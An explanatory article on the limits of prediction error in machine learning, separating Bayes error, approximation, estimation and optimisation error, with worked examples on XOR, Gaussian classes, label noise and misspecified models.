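# Bayes error and approximation error: the limits of prediction that more training data does not remove

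## The parts of a prediction error, and which of them training data can reduce

A predictor is a rule that turns information about a case, such as a patient's test results, into a forecast, such as a diagnosis. In statistics and machine learning, people fit such rules to past cases with known outcomes. The fitted rule still makes mistakes on new cases, for several reasons. The information may not fully determine the outcome. The type of rule may be unable to express the true relationship between the information and the outcome. There may also have been too few past cases to pick out the best rule of that type.

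Adding training examples is only sure to help when the error comes from having too few of them. Incomplete information sets a minimum error, which statisticians call the Bayes error. An unsuitable type of rule raises that minimum, and the increase is called the approximation error. When a predictor stops improving with more examples, either one may be responsible. Better information can reduce the Bayes error, and a different type of rule can reduce the approximation error.

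### Features, risk and the best possible rule

The features of a case (X) are the inputs a predictor receives about it, and the outcome (Y) is the thing to predict. For a bank, X might be an applicant's income and debts, and Y whether the applicant repays a loan. The population is the joint distribution of X and Y, which describes how often each combination of features and outcome occurs.

A loss function assigns a number to each mistake. For yes-or-no outcomes, the usual loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. For quantities, it is often the square of the difference between prediction and outcome. The risk R(f) of a predictor f is its average loss over new cases from the population. With the 0/1 loss, risk is the share of new cases that f gets wrong.

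The Bayes predictor is the rule with the lowest risk among all possible rules from X to Y, and the Bayes error (R*) is its risk. To write the rule down, one would need full knowledge of the joint distribution. Under 0/1 loss it predicts, for each value of the features, the most frequent outcome among cases with that value. Under squared error it predicts their average outcome, as Maddison, in *Bias-Variance Decomposition*, shows in a few lines. For a case with features x and a prediction y, the expected loss is

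E[(y − Y)² | x] = (y − E[Y | x])² + Var(Y | x).

The prediction y appears only in the squared term on the right, which is zero when y equals the average outcome E[Y | x]. The remaining term is the variance of Y among cases with identical features, and no choice of y affects it. The average of that variance over the population is the Bayes error for squared loss.

A learning method searches only a model class (F), the set of functions it can output, such as all straight-line fits or all settings of the weights in a given neural network. Some restriction like this is unavoidable. In *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) prove a "no free lunch" theorem about methods that learn yes-or-no labels from a sample smaller than half the number of possible inputs. For any such method, there is a population on which some function makes no mistakes, yet the method's output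 errs on at least an eighth of new cases with probability at least one in seven. The labels in the sample carry no information about the labels of other inputs unless one assumes something that connects them. Choosing F is one way to make such an assumption, which can be wrong.

### The decomposition

Three functions in F matter for the accounting. Let g be the function in F with the lowest risk in the population, let h be the function in F that fits the sample best, and let f be the function that the training procedure actually returns. Then

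R(f) = R* + [R(g) − R*] + [R(h) − R(g)] + [R(f) − R(h)],

or, in words, risk = Bayes error + approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error. R(g) and R(h) cancel, as does the second R*, so the identity holds for any loss function by arithmetic alone. Everything above the Bayes error, R(f) − R*, is the excess risk. The terms differ in what they depend on:

| Term | Population | Model class | Sample | Training procedure |
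|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes error | yes | no | no | no |
| Approximation error | yes | yes | no | no |
| Estimation error | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Optimisation error | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The sample size n occurs nowhere in the definition of the Bayes error or of the approximation error. With the features and the model class fixed, a thousand cases and a billion cases leave both terms exactly where they were. (Some methods enlarge F as cases accumulate, and the enlargement can then lower the approximation error.)

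Estimation error falls as n grows, provided that the class F is not too rich. For yes-or-no outcomes, F must have a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show that if this dimension is d, the number of cases that guarantees an estimation error below ε grows in proportion to d/ε². Halving ε therefore takes about four times as many cases. Richer classes have a smaller approximation error, but their larger d means that they need more cases to guarantee the same limit on estimation error.

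The split into approximation and estimation error goes back to work by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis in the 1970s. Bottou and Bousquet added the optimisation term in 2007 in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, pointing out that finding the best fit to a sample can take a great deal of computation and that the sample only approximates the population. When computing time is the main constraint, it can be better to stop each fit early and use the time saved on more cases. Rosenberg notes in *Excess Risk Decomposition* (2018) that optimisation error can even be negative, since a function that fits the sample slightly worse may do better in the population.

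Terminology varies. In Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook, "approximation error" means all of R(g), including the Bayes error, so it is comparable with the term above only after subtracting R*. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaces estimation error with "statistical error", the largest gap, over all functions in the class, between average loss on the sample and risk in the population. This definition gives an upper bound on the excess risk instead of an exact identity. The approximation term is the same in the bound and the identity.

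### A worked example

Let A and B be two fair coin flips, each 0 or 1. The outcome Y is their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if A and B differ and 0 if they match. A hidden bit C equals 1 with probability 0.1 and flips Y when it does. The loss is 0/1, so every risk below is an error rate.

Suppose the features are A and B. The Bayes predictor predicts 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. It is wrong exactly when C flips the outcome, so the Bayes error is 0.10.

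Now let the model class consist of linear threshold rules, which predict 1 when w₁A + w₂B is greater than some threshold t. No choice of weights reproduces XOR. To predict 0 for the cell (0,0), the rule needs t ≥ 0. To predict 1 for (1,0) and (0,1), it needs w₁ > t and w₂ > t. But then w₁ + w₂ > 2t ≥ t, and the rule predicts 1 for (1,1) as well, where XOR is 0. The best linear rules agree with XOR in three of the four cells; "predict 1 when A + B > 0.5" is one of them. Each cell holds a quarter of the population. The rule errs at a rate of 0.1 in the three cells where it agrees with XOR and at 0.9 in the fourth, which gives

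¾ × 0.1 + ¼ × 0.9 = 0.30.

The approximation error is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20.

Estimation error disappears quickly here. Once the majority outcome in the sample is the correct one in each of the four cells, the best-fitting linear rule gets exactly one cell wrong and has an error rate of 0.30, the lowest any linear rule can achieve. A hundred cases are nearly always enough for this. A million more would leave the error rate at 0.30, whereas a lookup table with one entry per cell, trained on the original hundred, would reach 0.10.

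Suppose next that someone finds a way to measure C. The three features together determine Y, so the Bayes error falls to 0. The best linear rule still misses one cell in four among cases with C = 0. It also misses one in four among cases with C = 1, where the correct answers are those of XOR reversed, which no linear rule can express either. The lowest error rate a linear rule can reach is therefore 0.25, which "predict 1 when A + B − C > 0.5" attains, and all of it is approximation error. An analyst who tried only linear rules would see the error rate fall from 0.30 to 0.25 and might well conclude that C was hardly worth measuring, even though measuring it removed all of the Bayes error.

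Estimation error often persists at much larger sample sizes than in the XOR example. Rosenberg gives a case with points of two colours scattered evenly over a square. A point is orange with probability 0.9 on one side of the diagonal and 0.1 on the other, so the Bayes error is again 0.10. The model classes are decision trees of limited depth, which split the square parallel to its sides and can only approximate the diagonal with a staircase. The best possible tree has an error rate of 0.125 at depth 4 and 0.102 at depth 8. Trees that Rosenberg fitted to 1,024 points exceeded these minimums, with error rates of 0.144 at depth 4 and 0.162 at depth 8. The depth-8 error fell to 0.146 with 2,048 points and to 0.121 with 8,192, which is below the minimum for depth 4. Depth 8 was therefore the worse choice with 1,024 points, despite its lower minimum error, but the better choice with 8,192.

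### Why this is not the same as bias and variance

Many textbooks split prediction error another way, by considering what would happen if we drew many training sets of the same size and fitted a predictor to each. Bias measures how far the average of these predictors is from the Bayes predictor, and variance measures how much they scatter around that average. Maddison shows that under squared error, the expected risk is the Bayes error plus the squared bias plus the variance.

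In *Bias/Variance Is Not the Same as Approximation/Estimation*, Brown and Ali (2024) prove, for a family of losses that includes squared error, that bias is approximation error plus one part of the expected estimation error, and that variance is expected optimisation error plus the other part. They criticise publications that equate bias with approximation error and variance with estimation error. The two splits give the same numbers for ordinary least squares regression, but in general they differ, because the average of many functions from F need not belong to F. The average may then predict better than any function in F, and the bias can be zero while the approximation error is positive.

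The XOR example behaves this way. With A and B as features and a large enough sample, the fitted linear rule misses one cell, and which one depends on the sample. By symmetry, each cell is missed in a quarter of training sets, so in any given cell three quarters of the fitted rules agree with XOR. For error rates, Brown and Ali replace the average prediction across training sets with the most common one, which here is correct in all four cells. On their definitions, the bias is therefore 0 and the variance is 0.20, while the approximation error is 0.20 and the estimation error is practically 0. More training cases do not reduce this variance. Brown and Ali found a similar pattern in an experiment with regression trees on synthetic data, where the bias was zero beyond depth 6 but the approximation error was not. A low measured bias is therefore poor evidence that a model class is rich enough.

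### Three meanings of "more data"

People who ask for more data may mean more cases (additional rows in a table of past observations), more features (additional columns), or better measurement (more accurate entries in the existing rows and columns). *JUCAL* (2026), which describes a method for calibrating the uncertainty estimates of classifiers, discusses this ambiguity and avoids the phrase "more data" because extra rows and extra columns have different effects.

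More cases reduce estimation error. More features can lower the Bayes error and can never raise it, because the Bayes predictor can ignore a useless column, but extra features may well increase estimation error. In the XOR example, measuring C turns four cells into eight, and the four cells with C = 1 each hold only 2.5% of the population. In a sample of 100 cases, at least one of those four is empty more than a quarter of the time, and a lookup table then has no data for predicting cases in that cell.

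Better measurement lowers the Bayes error without adding examples or variables. Suppose a clerk records A wrongly in one case out of ten. Predictions from the recorded A and B are then wrong whenever either the clerk's error or C reverses the outcome but not both, which happens with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Recording A correctly brings the Bayes error back to 0.10.

| What the features contain | Bayes error | Best linear rule | Approximation error |
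|---|---|---|---|
| A with 10% recording mistakes, and B | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| A and B, both accurate | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| A, B and C, all accurate | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The approximation error rises as the features become more informative, because there is more information that an unsuitable model class fails to use. A project with better features may therefore need a new type of model before it benefits much from them.

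Whether additional cases help also depends on where they come from. The decomposition assumes that the sample and the future cases belong to the same population, and Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives an example in which they don't. All training cases have X = 0, where the outcome is a coin flip, but the forecaster needs a prediction at X = 1, where the outcome equals a fixed but unknown bit. The forecaster can learn the bit from a single case at X = 1, but not from any number of cases at X = 0.

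Young criticizes two terms that work on machine learning often uses in place of the decomposition. Aleatoric uncertainty is attributed to chance, and epistemic uncertainty to missing knowledge. Many writers add that data can reduce only the epistemic kind. In Young's example, the uncertainty comes entirely from missing knowledge, but more data of the same kind never reduces it.

The boundary between the two also depends on which features the forecaster has. A coin toss normally counts as chance, but *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the full physical state of the coin could predict it better than chance. Likewise, the bit C is noise to a forecaster who has only A and B, but becomes a feature if the forecaster can measure it. Approximation error doesn't fit neatly under either label. *JUCAL* warns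 that when the model class is too narrow, the usual estimates count approximation error as aleatoric. A forecaster who fits linear rules to A and B could therefore mistake the whole error rate of 0.30 for chance, although a different type of rule would remove two thirds of it.

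## Theory of the Bayes error: why missing information sets a floor

Once the population and features are fixed, one can write the Bayes error as an average over cases without choosing a model or collecting examples. The formula depends on the loss function, but the reasons no predictor can get below the Bayes error are the same for every loss function.

### Formulas for three losses

For a yes-or-no outcome, let η(x) be the probability that Y = 1 among cases with features x. A rule that predicts 1 for these cases is wrong with probability 1 − η(x), and a rule that predicts 0 is wrong with probability η(x). The Bayes predictor makes whichever prediction is less likely to be wrong, so its average error rate is

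R* = E[min(η(X), 1 − η(X))].

With more than two classes, it predicts the most probable one, and R* is one minus the average probability of that class.

Because R* is an average, it depends on which cases are common. Suppose a blood test has three possible readings, and that 2% of patients with a low reading have a disease, 50% of those with a middle reading and 98% of those with a high one. In a clinic where 10% of patients have the middle reading, the Bayes error is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.068. If a specialist clinic that receives the doubtful cases used the same test and 60% of its patients had the middle reading, its Bayes error would be 0.4 × 0.02 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.308.

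Maddison's identity gives the Bayes error for squared loss, R* = E[Var(Y | X)], which is the average variance of the outcome among cases with identical features. The total variance of Y is R* plus the variance of E[Y | X], so no predictor can explain more than a fraction 1 − R*/Var(Y) of the variance of Y.

Cross-entropy is the usual loss for predictors that output probabilities, including language models. If a predictor gives probability q(y | x) to the outcome that occurs, its loss is −log q(y | x). Let p(y | x) be the true probabilities. The expected loss for cases with features x is then

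−Σ p(y | x) log q(y | x) = −Σ p(y | x) log p(y | x) + Σ p(y | x) log [p(y | x)/q(y | x)],

where the sums run over the possible outcomes. The first term on the right is the entropy of Y given x, which does not involve q. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it cannot be negative. To see this, use the fact that the natural logarithm of t is at most t − 1. It follows that Σ p log(q/p) ≤ Σ p(q/p − 1) = Σ q − Σ p ≤ 0, and the divergence is minus the left-hand side. The best a predictor can do is to report the true probabilities, and the Bayes error is the conditional entropy H(Y | X), the average of the first term over the population.

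The three formulas express the same uncertainty on different scales. When the less likely outcome has a probability of 10% for every input, as in the XOR example with two features, the Bayes error is 0.10 for 0/1 loss, 0.09 for squared error and 0.469 bits for cross-entropy.

### Why no learned rule gets below it

Any learning method, trained on any sample, produces a rule f that is a function of the features, so R(f) ≥ R* by the definition of the Bayes error.

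The argument assumes that new cases are independent of the training sample. If the test cases also appear in it, a rule can store their outcomes. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) point out in *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration* that a test error close to or below the Bayes error may be a sign of this. A small test set can also produce such a result by luck. If the Bayes error is 15.9%, the Bayes predictor's own error rate on 100 test cases has a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points.

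Some methods approach this limit as training cases accumulate. The k-nearest-neighbour method predicts by majority vote among the k training cases most similar to the new one. Stone showed in 1977 that its risk approaches R* for every population, provided that k grows without limit while k/n shrinks to zero (recounted in Cannings, Fan and Samworth, 2018, *Classification with imperfect training labels*). The number of cases needed to get close to R* depends on the population, and no method can guarantee a rate of convergence that holds for all populations.

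### Adding, processing and transforming features

If R*(X) is the Bayes error with features X, then adding a feature Z gives R*(X, Z) ≤ R*(X) for any loss, because a rule can ignore Z.

Whether the inequality is strict depends on the loss. Cross-entropy falls whenever Z changes the probabilities of the outcomes for some cases with the same X, and squared error falls whenever Z changes their average outcome. The error rate falls only if Z changes the best guess. If η = 0.3 for every case and a new feature splits the population into halves with η = 0.1 and η = 0.5, predicting 0 remains a best guess in both halves, so the lowest possible error rate stays at 0.3.

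| Loss | Bayes error without Z | Bayes error with Z |
|---|---|---|
| 0/1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Squared error | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Cross-entropy (bits) | 0.88 | 0.73 |

Someone who judged this feature by the error rate would discard it, although it makes the predicted probabilities considerably better.

Ranking features one at a time is also unreliable. In 1971 Godfried Toussaint constructed an example with three yes-or-no measurements that are independent within each class. Used alone, they have Bayes errors of 10%, 12.5% and 15%. The best two together have a Bayes error of 8.3%, but the worst two together have a Bayes error of 5.9%. Cover and Van Campenhout proved in 1977 that any ranking of feature sets can occur, provided that no set does worse than its own subsets. A method guaranteed to find the best set of a given size therefore has to try every set of that size, at least for some populations.

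Processing the existing features, which replaces X with t(X), cannot lower the Bayes error. Any rule g on the processed features makes the same predictions as the rule g(t(x)) on the original ones, so R*(t(X)) ≥ R*(X). The same holds for random processing, such as adding noise. For each fixed value of the noise, the prediction is a function of X and has a risk of at least R*(X), so the average risk over noise values is also at least R*(X).

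Turgeman and Tirer (2025) prove the result for two classes, whenever Z depends on Y only through X, in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* The result is the error-rate counterpart of the data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory that processing a signal cannot increase the information it contains about something else. The result applies even to a denoising program trained beforehand on other images, because the program's output for a new image still depends on the label only through the noisy image. Denoising therefore cannot lower the Bayes error.

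An invertible transformation t leaves the Bayes error unchanged, because neither processing X into t(X) nor processing t(X) back into X can lower it. Examples include converting Fahrenheit to Celsius and taking the logarithm of an income. *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality* (Theisen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) proves the same result with probability densities and uses it to calculate exact Bayes errors for artificial images that an invertible network generates from Gaussian noise.

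Invertible transformations leave the Bayes error unchanged, but *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff* (2019) notes that many non-invertible ones do too, because the information they lose is irrelevant to the class. In the extreme case, replacing all the features with the single number η(X) keeps everything needed for the best decision, however the two kinds of mistake are weighted. Keeping only the Bayes predictor's yes-or-no answer also preserves the lowest error rate, but it isn't enough for someone who later decides that missing a disease is ten times as bad as a false alarm.

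### Fano's inequality

Conditional entropy and error rate both measure how much the features leave undetermined, and Robert Fano derived an inequality between them in the early 1950s. Suppose that Y has K possible values and that a predictor is wrong with probability P. With entropy in bits,

H(Y | X) ≤ h(P) + P log₂(K − 1),

where h(P) = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability P.

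In the proof, someone who already knows the features and the prediction is told the outcome in two steps. The first step is to tell them whether the prediction was right, which has an entropy of at most h(P). If it was right, they now know the outcome. If it was wrong, which happens with probability P, the second step is to tell them which of the other K − 1 values occurred, which has an entropy of at most log₂(K − 1). The two steps together fully specify the outcome, so H(Y | X) is at most h(P) + P log₂(K − 1).

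Since the inequality holds for every predictor, it gives a lower limit on the Bayes error. Suppose there are ten classes and the features leave one bit of uncertainty on average. Solving h(P) + P log₂ 9 = 1 gives P = 0.135, so every predictor is wrong in at least 13.5% of cases. The Bayes error may be much higher. If the features always narrow the ten classes to two equally likely ones, the conditional entropy is also one bit, but the best predictor is wrong half the time. The limit of 13.5% is exact only when every case has the same chance of error and the nine wrong classes are equally likely.

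*An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) surveys how the inequality is used to prove that no algorithm can solve a problem, in areas from group testing to convex optimization. In these proofs, X is typically an entire data set and Y is the unknown quantity to be estimated from it. The inequality shows how many observations any method would need.

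The inequality is harder to apply to a real prediction task because H(Y | X) is unknown. A trained model's cross-entropy equals H(Y | X) plus the model's excess risk, so using it in place of H(Y | X) can give a "lower limit" above the true Bayes error.

### A Gaussian example

Suppose two classes are equally common and a feature has a Gaussian distribution in each, with the same standard deviation and means two standard deviations apart. The Bayes predictor puts its threshold halfway between the means. It is wrong when a case lies more than one standard deviation from the mean of its own class, in the direction of the other class. This happens with probability Q(1) = 15.9%, where Q(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds z.

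More generally, the Bayes error is Q(Δ/2), where Δ is the distance between the class means in standard deviations. Theisen and colleagues give the version for several features, which requires both classes to have the same covariance matrix Σ. Then Δ² = (μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₂), where μ₁ and μ₂ are the class mean vectors.

When features are independent within each class, their squared distances add. A second feature as good as the first gives Δ = √(2² + 2²) = 2.83 and a Bayes error of Q(1.41) = 7.9%. Measurement noise lowers Δ. If the noise has the same standard deviation as the feature has within a class, the variance doubles, Δ falls to 2/√2 = 1.41, and the Bayes error rises to Q(0.71) = 24.0%.

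| What the predictor receives | Δ | Bayes error |
|---|---|---|
| One feature, one noisy reading | 1.41 | 24.0% |
| One feature, average of four noisy readings | 1.79 | 18.6% |
| One feature, measured exactly | 2.00 | 15.9% |
| Two independent features | 2.83 | 7.9% |
| One feature, plus another that is useless alone but has a correlation of 0.8 with it | 3.33 | 4.8% |
| Four independent features | 4.00 | 2.3% |

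Repeated readings of the same feature can lower the Bayes error to 15.9% but no further, whereas adding enough new independent features of equal quality can bring it arbitrarily close to zero.

The feature with the correlation of 0.8 has the same distribution in both classes, so on its own it predicts no better than a coin flip. It helps because it accounts for part of the first feature's variation within each class. For example, the temperature of a measuring instrument may be unrelated to a patient's disease, but someone who knows the temperature can correct the instrument's reading.

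The 15.9% also depends on the classes being equally common. Cannings and colleagues give an example in which the classes are again two standard deviations apart, but one is nine times as common as the other. The Bayes error there is 7.0%, although the features are no more informative. Always predicting the common class would give an error rate of only 10%, and the Bayes predictor still misses 54% of the rare class.

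### Why extra features can make a trained predictor worse

As in the XOR example, extra features can increase estimation error even while they lower the Bayes error. Turgeman and Tirer work out the size of this effect for two equally common Gaussian classes. They assume d features that are independent within each class and have equal variances. Their classifier estimates the mean of each class from N examples and assigns a new case to the class with the nearer mean. With S = (Δ/2)², its error rate when d is large is approximately

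Q(√S / √(1 + (1 + d/(2S))/N + d/(4SN²))).

As N grows, the denominator approaches 1 and the error rate approaches Q(√S), the Bayes error. At any finite N, adding features without increasing S raises the error rate, because the classifier has to estimate more coordinates of each mean and the estimation errors add up.

Adding features can raise a classifier's error rate even while lowering the Bayes error. Adding 999 very weak features, each with class means only 0.045 standard deviations apart, to the single strong feature in the Gaussian example lowers the Bayes error from 15.9% to 11.0%. With 100 examples per class, a classifier that uses only the strong feature is within 0.1 percentage points of the 15.9% Bayes error for that feature, but the formula gives an error rate of 27.8% for one that uses all thousand features. With 1,000 examples per class, the larger classifier has the lower error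 rate, at 14.4%, and with 10,000 it reaches 11.4%.

This also explains why processing the features often helps, even though it cannot lower the Bayes error. Turgeman and Tirer prove that reducing the dimensions while keeping the direction that separates the classes lowers the approximate error rate for every finite N. One can learn a suitable reduction from unlabelled cases. In simulations with 10,000 training examples, reducing 2,000 dimensions to 1,000 still removed about 5% or 6% of the errors, depending on how far apart the classes were.

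They found a similar pattern with neural networks on noisy photographs from CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Removing noise before classification lowered the error rate, but the benefit shrank once the training set was large. The denoiser had learned from 15,000 clean images that the classifier never saw, so some of the benefit could have come from the additional data. But the results were similar when they trained a denoiser without clean images.

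Even with unlimited training data, adding a feature that does not lower the Bayes error can raise the error rate of some methods. One example is the nearest-neighbour method with k fixed at 3. With unlimited examples, it in effect takes a majority vote among three random outcomes from cases identical to the new one. Suppose that a feature splits the population into equal halves with η = 0.05 and η = 0.95. The Bayes error is 5%, and the three-neighbour vote is wrong in 5.7% of cases. Now suppose that a second feature splits the first half equally into η = 0 and η = 0.1, and the second half equally into η = 0.9 and η = 1. The best guesses and the Bayes error stay the same, but the error rate of the vote rises to 6.1%.

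### Errors in the recorded outcome

The outcomes in a data set may themselves be wrong, for instance because a doctor made a mistaken diagnosis. Suppose that the recorded label Y′ differs from the true label Y with the same probability ρ in every case, and that ρ is below one half. The probability of a recorded 1 is then ρ + (1 − 2ρ)η(x), which means that

P(Y′ = 1 | x) − ½ = (1 − 2ρ)(η(x) − ½).

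Both sides have the same sign, so the best guess for the recorded label is also the best guess for the true one. A method that approaches the Bayes predictor for its training labels will therefore approach the Bayes error for true labels, even if 30% or 40% of the training labels are wrong.

Cannings and colleagues extend this result to error probabilities that vary with the features and the true class, as long as the errors are not so frequent or so lopsided that they change the best guess. Under slightly stronger conditions, they show that a classifier's excess risk on true labels is at most a constant times its excess risk on recorded labels. Nearest-neighbour methods meet the requirements if k grows at a suitable rate. Support vector machines, another common type of classifier, meet them if the features are bounded.

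Noisy labels still slow learning. For nearest-neighbour methods with at least five features, Cannings and colleagues find that constant label noise multiplies the variance part of the excess risk by 1/(1 − 2ρ)² and does not change the bias part. Their formula implies that n noisy labels are about as useful as (1 − 2ρ)²n clean ones. With 30% of labels wrong, learning needs about six times as many examples as it would with clean labels. They also describe noise that speeds learning up. In doubtful cases, an annotator may be more likely to record the best guess than the outcome that occurred, which makes the best guess easier to learn.

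For some methods, label noise adds error that remains however large the training sample is. In the example with a Bayes error of 7.0%, Cannings and colleagues flipped 30% of the training labels and averaged the results of 1,000 repetitions. As the sample grew, the error rates of the nearest-neighbour method and the support vector machine came close to 7.0%, but that of linear discriminant analysis did not. Linear discriminant analysis estimates the frequency and mean of each class and derives a linear rule from them. The flipped labels make the rare class appear to contain 34% of cases instead of 10%, and they pull the estimated means together. The formula that Cannings and colleagues derive gives a limiting error rate of 8.6%. The Bayes predictor in this example is itself a linear rule, so the excess error does not come from restricting the method to linear rules.

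One-sided errors can cause any method that learns only from the recorded labels to fail. Suppose doctors miss 40% of the patients who have a disease but never diagnose it in a healthy person. A patient whose probability of disease is η(x) then has a recorded diagnosis with probability 0.6η(x), which exceeds one half only when η(x) is above 0.83. Even with unlimited examples, a predictor would learn to answer "healthy" for patients whose probability of disease is 70%.

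Errors in the test labels are a different problem. A prediction disagrees with the recorded label if it is right and the label is wrong, or if it is wrong and the label is right. With constant noise, the measured error rate is therefore

(1 − R)ρ + R(1 − ρ) = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)R,

where R is the error rate on true labels. If 5% of test labels are wrong, the Bayes predictor in the one-feature Gaussian example has a measured error rate of 19.3% instead of 15.9%, and even a perfect predictor scores 5%. More training examples do not change this, and more test cases with equally unreliable labels only make the estimate of 19.3% more precise. Differences between predictors also shrink by the factor 1 − 2ρ. Someone who knows ρ can solve the equation for R, but only if the noise really is the same in every case.

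The same distinction applies to squared error. Suppose the recorded outcome is the true outcome plus independent noise with mean zero. The noise does not change E[Y | X], so enough training examples will average it out. In the test data, it adds its variance to the lowest error any predictor can achieve.

Whether such noise counts toward the Bayes error depends on what Y stands for. Ushio and colleagues describe two classes that do not overlap but whose labels flip with probability ν. If ν is below one half, the Bayes error is ν when Y is the recorded label and zero when Y is the class itself. A benchmark measures error against the recorded labels unless someone corrects its test labels.

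## Theory of approximation error: why an unsuitable model class sets a floor

A learning method can only return a function from its model class F, so more training cases only help it compare the functions in F. On a large sample, the average loss of any one function is close to its risk. If F is not too rich, this is true of all its functions at once, so the function that fits the sample best has nearly the lowest risk in F. The method therefore converges to the best function in F, which may be far from the Bayes predictor. Györfi (2018), in *Nonparametric Estimations and Predictions*, calls this a big drawback of methods that assume a formula with a few unknown coefficients, such as linear regression.

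### A straight line fitted to a curve

Let X be uniform on [−1, 1] and let Y = X². There is no noise, so the Bayes error is 0. The model class consists of all straight lines a + bX, and the loss is squared error. Since X and X³ both average 0, X² averages 1/3 and X⁴ averages 1/5, the risk of a line is

E[(X² − a − bX)²] = 4/45 + (a − 1/3)² + b²/3,

where 4/45 = 1/5 − 1/9 is the variance of X². The last two terms are zero when a = 1/3 and b = 0. The best line is therefore flat at a height of 1/3, and the approximation error is 4/45, or about 0.0889.

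A line fitted by least squares to n points has an additional estimation error of about 8/(35n) on average when n is large. Its expected risk is 0.0912 with 100 points and 0.0889 with either 10,000 or a million.

The total variance of Y is also 4/45, so the best line explains none of it. An analyst who checked only the correlation between X and Y would find that it is zero and might drop X as useless, even though X determines Y exactly.

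One remedy is to add X² as a column in the linear regression. Processing a feature can lower the approximation error, though not the Bayes error. Here it removes the approximation error entirely, because the true relationship is a linear function of X and X².

The approximation error also depends on which cases are common. If X were uniform on [0, 1], the best line would be X − 1/6 and its risk would be 1/180, one sixteenth of the 4/45 on [−1, 1]. Most smooth curves are nearly straight over a short range, so a linear model can do well on a narrow population and badly on a broader one. The line fitted on [0, 1] would have a mean squared error of 0.67 on [−1, 1], more than seven times that of the flat line. A quadratic fitted on [0, 1] would make no error on either range.

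### Log loss and misspecified probability models

Statisticians call a probability model misspecified when none of its distributions is the true one. They usually fit such models by maximum likelihood, which picks the parameter θ that gives the observed outcomes the highest probability, or equivalently the lowest average log loss. Let g be the true distribution of Y and f_θ the model's distribution with parameter θ. Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), a set of lecture notes, derives the limit in a few lines. As the sample grows, the average log-probability of the outcomes approaches

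E[log f_θ(Y)] = E[log g(Y)] − D(g‖f_θ),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first term on the right does not depend on θ. Maximum likelihood therefore converges to the distribution in the model with the smallest divergence from the true one, provided that there is a single closest distribution and that some regularity conditions hold. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, gives a general treatment and credits Berk and Huber with first asking whether the method still converges when the model is wrong.

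Suppose waiting times for a bus are uniform between 0 and 10 minutes, and an analyst fits an exponential distribution, which has no maximum and makes short waits the most common. The maximum likelihood estimate of its rate is one divided by the average wait, which converges to 0.2 per minute. The fitted model gives a probability of 13.5% to waits of more than 10 minutes, which never happen. Its expected log loss exceeds that of the true distribution by 1 − ln 2 = 0.31 nats (0.44 bits), and this excess is the approximation error.

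The standard error of the estimated rate does not measure approximation error. The textbook formula, which assumes that the model is correct, gives 0.2/√n. The Stanford notes derive a formula that remains valid under misspecification, and it gives 0.115/√n here. Both shrink to zero as n grows because they measure the estimate's distance from the best rate within the exponential model, so a narrow confidence interval is not evidence of a small approximation error.

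The model closest to the true distribution in Kullback–Leibler divergence need not have the lowest error rate. In the earlier example with flipped training labels, linear discriminant analysis converged to an error rate of 8.6%, although another linear rule reached 7.0%. The method assumes a Gaussian distribution within each recorded class, but flipping the labels turns each class into a mixture of two Gaussians. The method therefore converges to the closest model of the assumed form, and its linear rule is not the best one.

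### Bayesian updating with a misspecified model

Bayesian updating starts with a prior weight for each candidate distribution and multiplies it by the probability that the candidate gave to the observed data. If one of countably many candidates is the true distribution, its share of the total weight approaches one as data accumulates. If none of them is, the weight usually concentrates on the candidate closest to the true distribution in Kullback–Leibler divergence, as with maximum likelihood. However, *Suboptimal behavior of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* (Grünwald and Langford, 2007) describes classification problems in which the weight never concentrates on the closest candidate.

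An earlier version of the paper by Grünwald and Langford includes a variant in which the best classifier is also the Bayes predictor. The outcome Y is a fair coin flip, the features are an endless list of bits x₀, x₁, x₂, …, and classifier j predicts that Y equals xⱼ. In 40% of cases, every bit equals Y. In the other 60%, x₀ differs from Y one time in three, and the other bits are independent coin flips. Classifier 0 then has an error rate of 20%, which is the Bayes error, and every other classifier has an error rate of 30%.

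After n cases, any particular classifier other than number 0 has made no mistakes with a probability of about 2^(−0.6n), since about 0.6n coin flips must all have come out right. But the list is endless, so a classifier with no mistakes is likely to appear among roughly the first 2^(0.6n). If the prior weights decline about as slowly as 1/j, this flawless classifier has a prior weight of around 2^(−0.6n), and it gave the observed labels a probability close to one. Classifier 0 has a large prior weight, but it was wrong in a fifth of the cases, so it gave the labels a probability of only about 2^(−0.72n). The flawless classifier therefore ends up with more weight, by a factor of about 2^(0.12n). It will be wrong in 30% of new cases, but by then another classifier further down the list will have made no mistakes, so the error rate of the top-weighted classifier stays at 30% for all large n.

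The approximation error is zero in this example, because classifier 0 is the Bayes predictor. The Bayesian model is misspecified in its noise assumption: it gives each classifier the same probability of being wrong in every case, whereas classifier 0 is wrong only in the hard ones. The additional 10 percentage points are estimation error that does not shrink with more data, which is possible because the class has infinite VC dimension.

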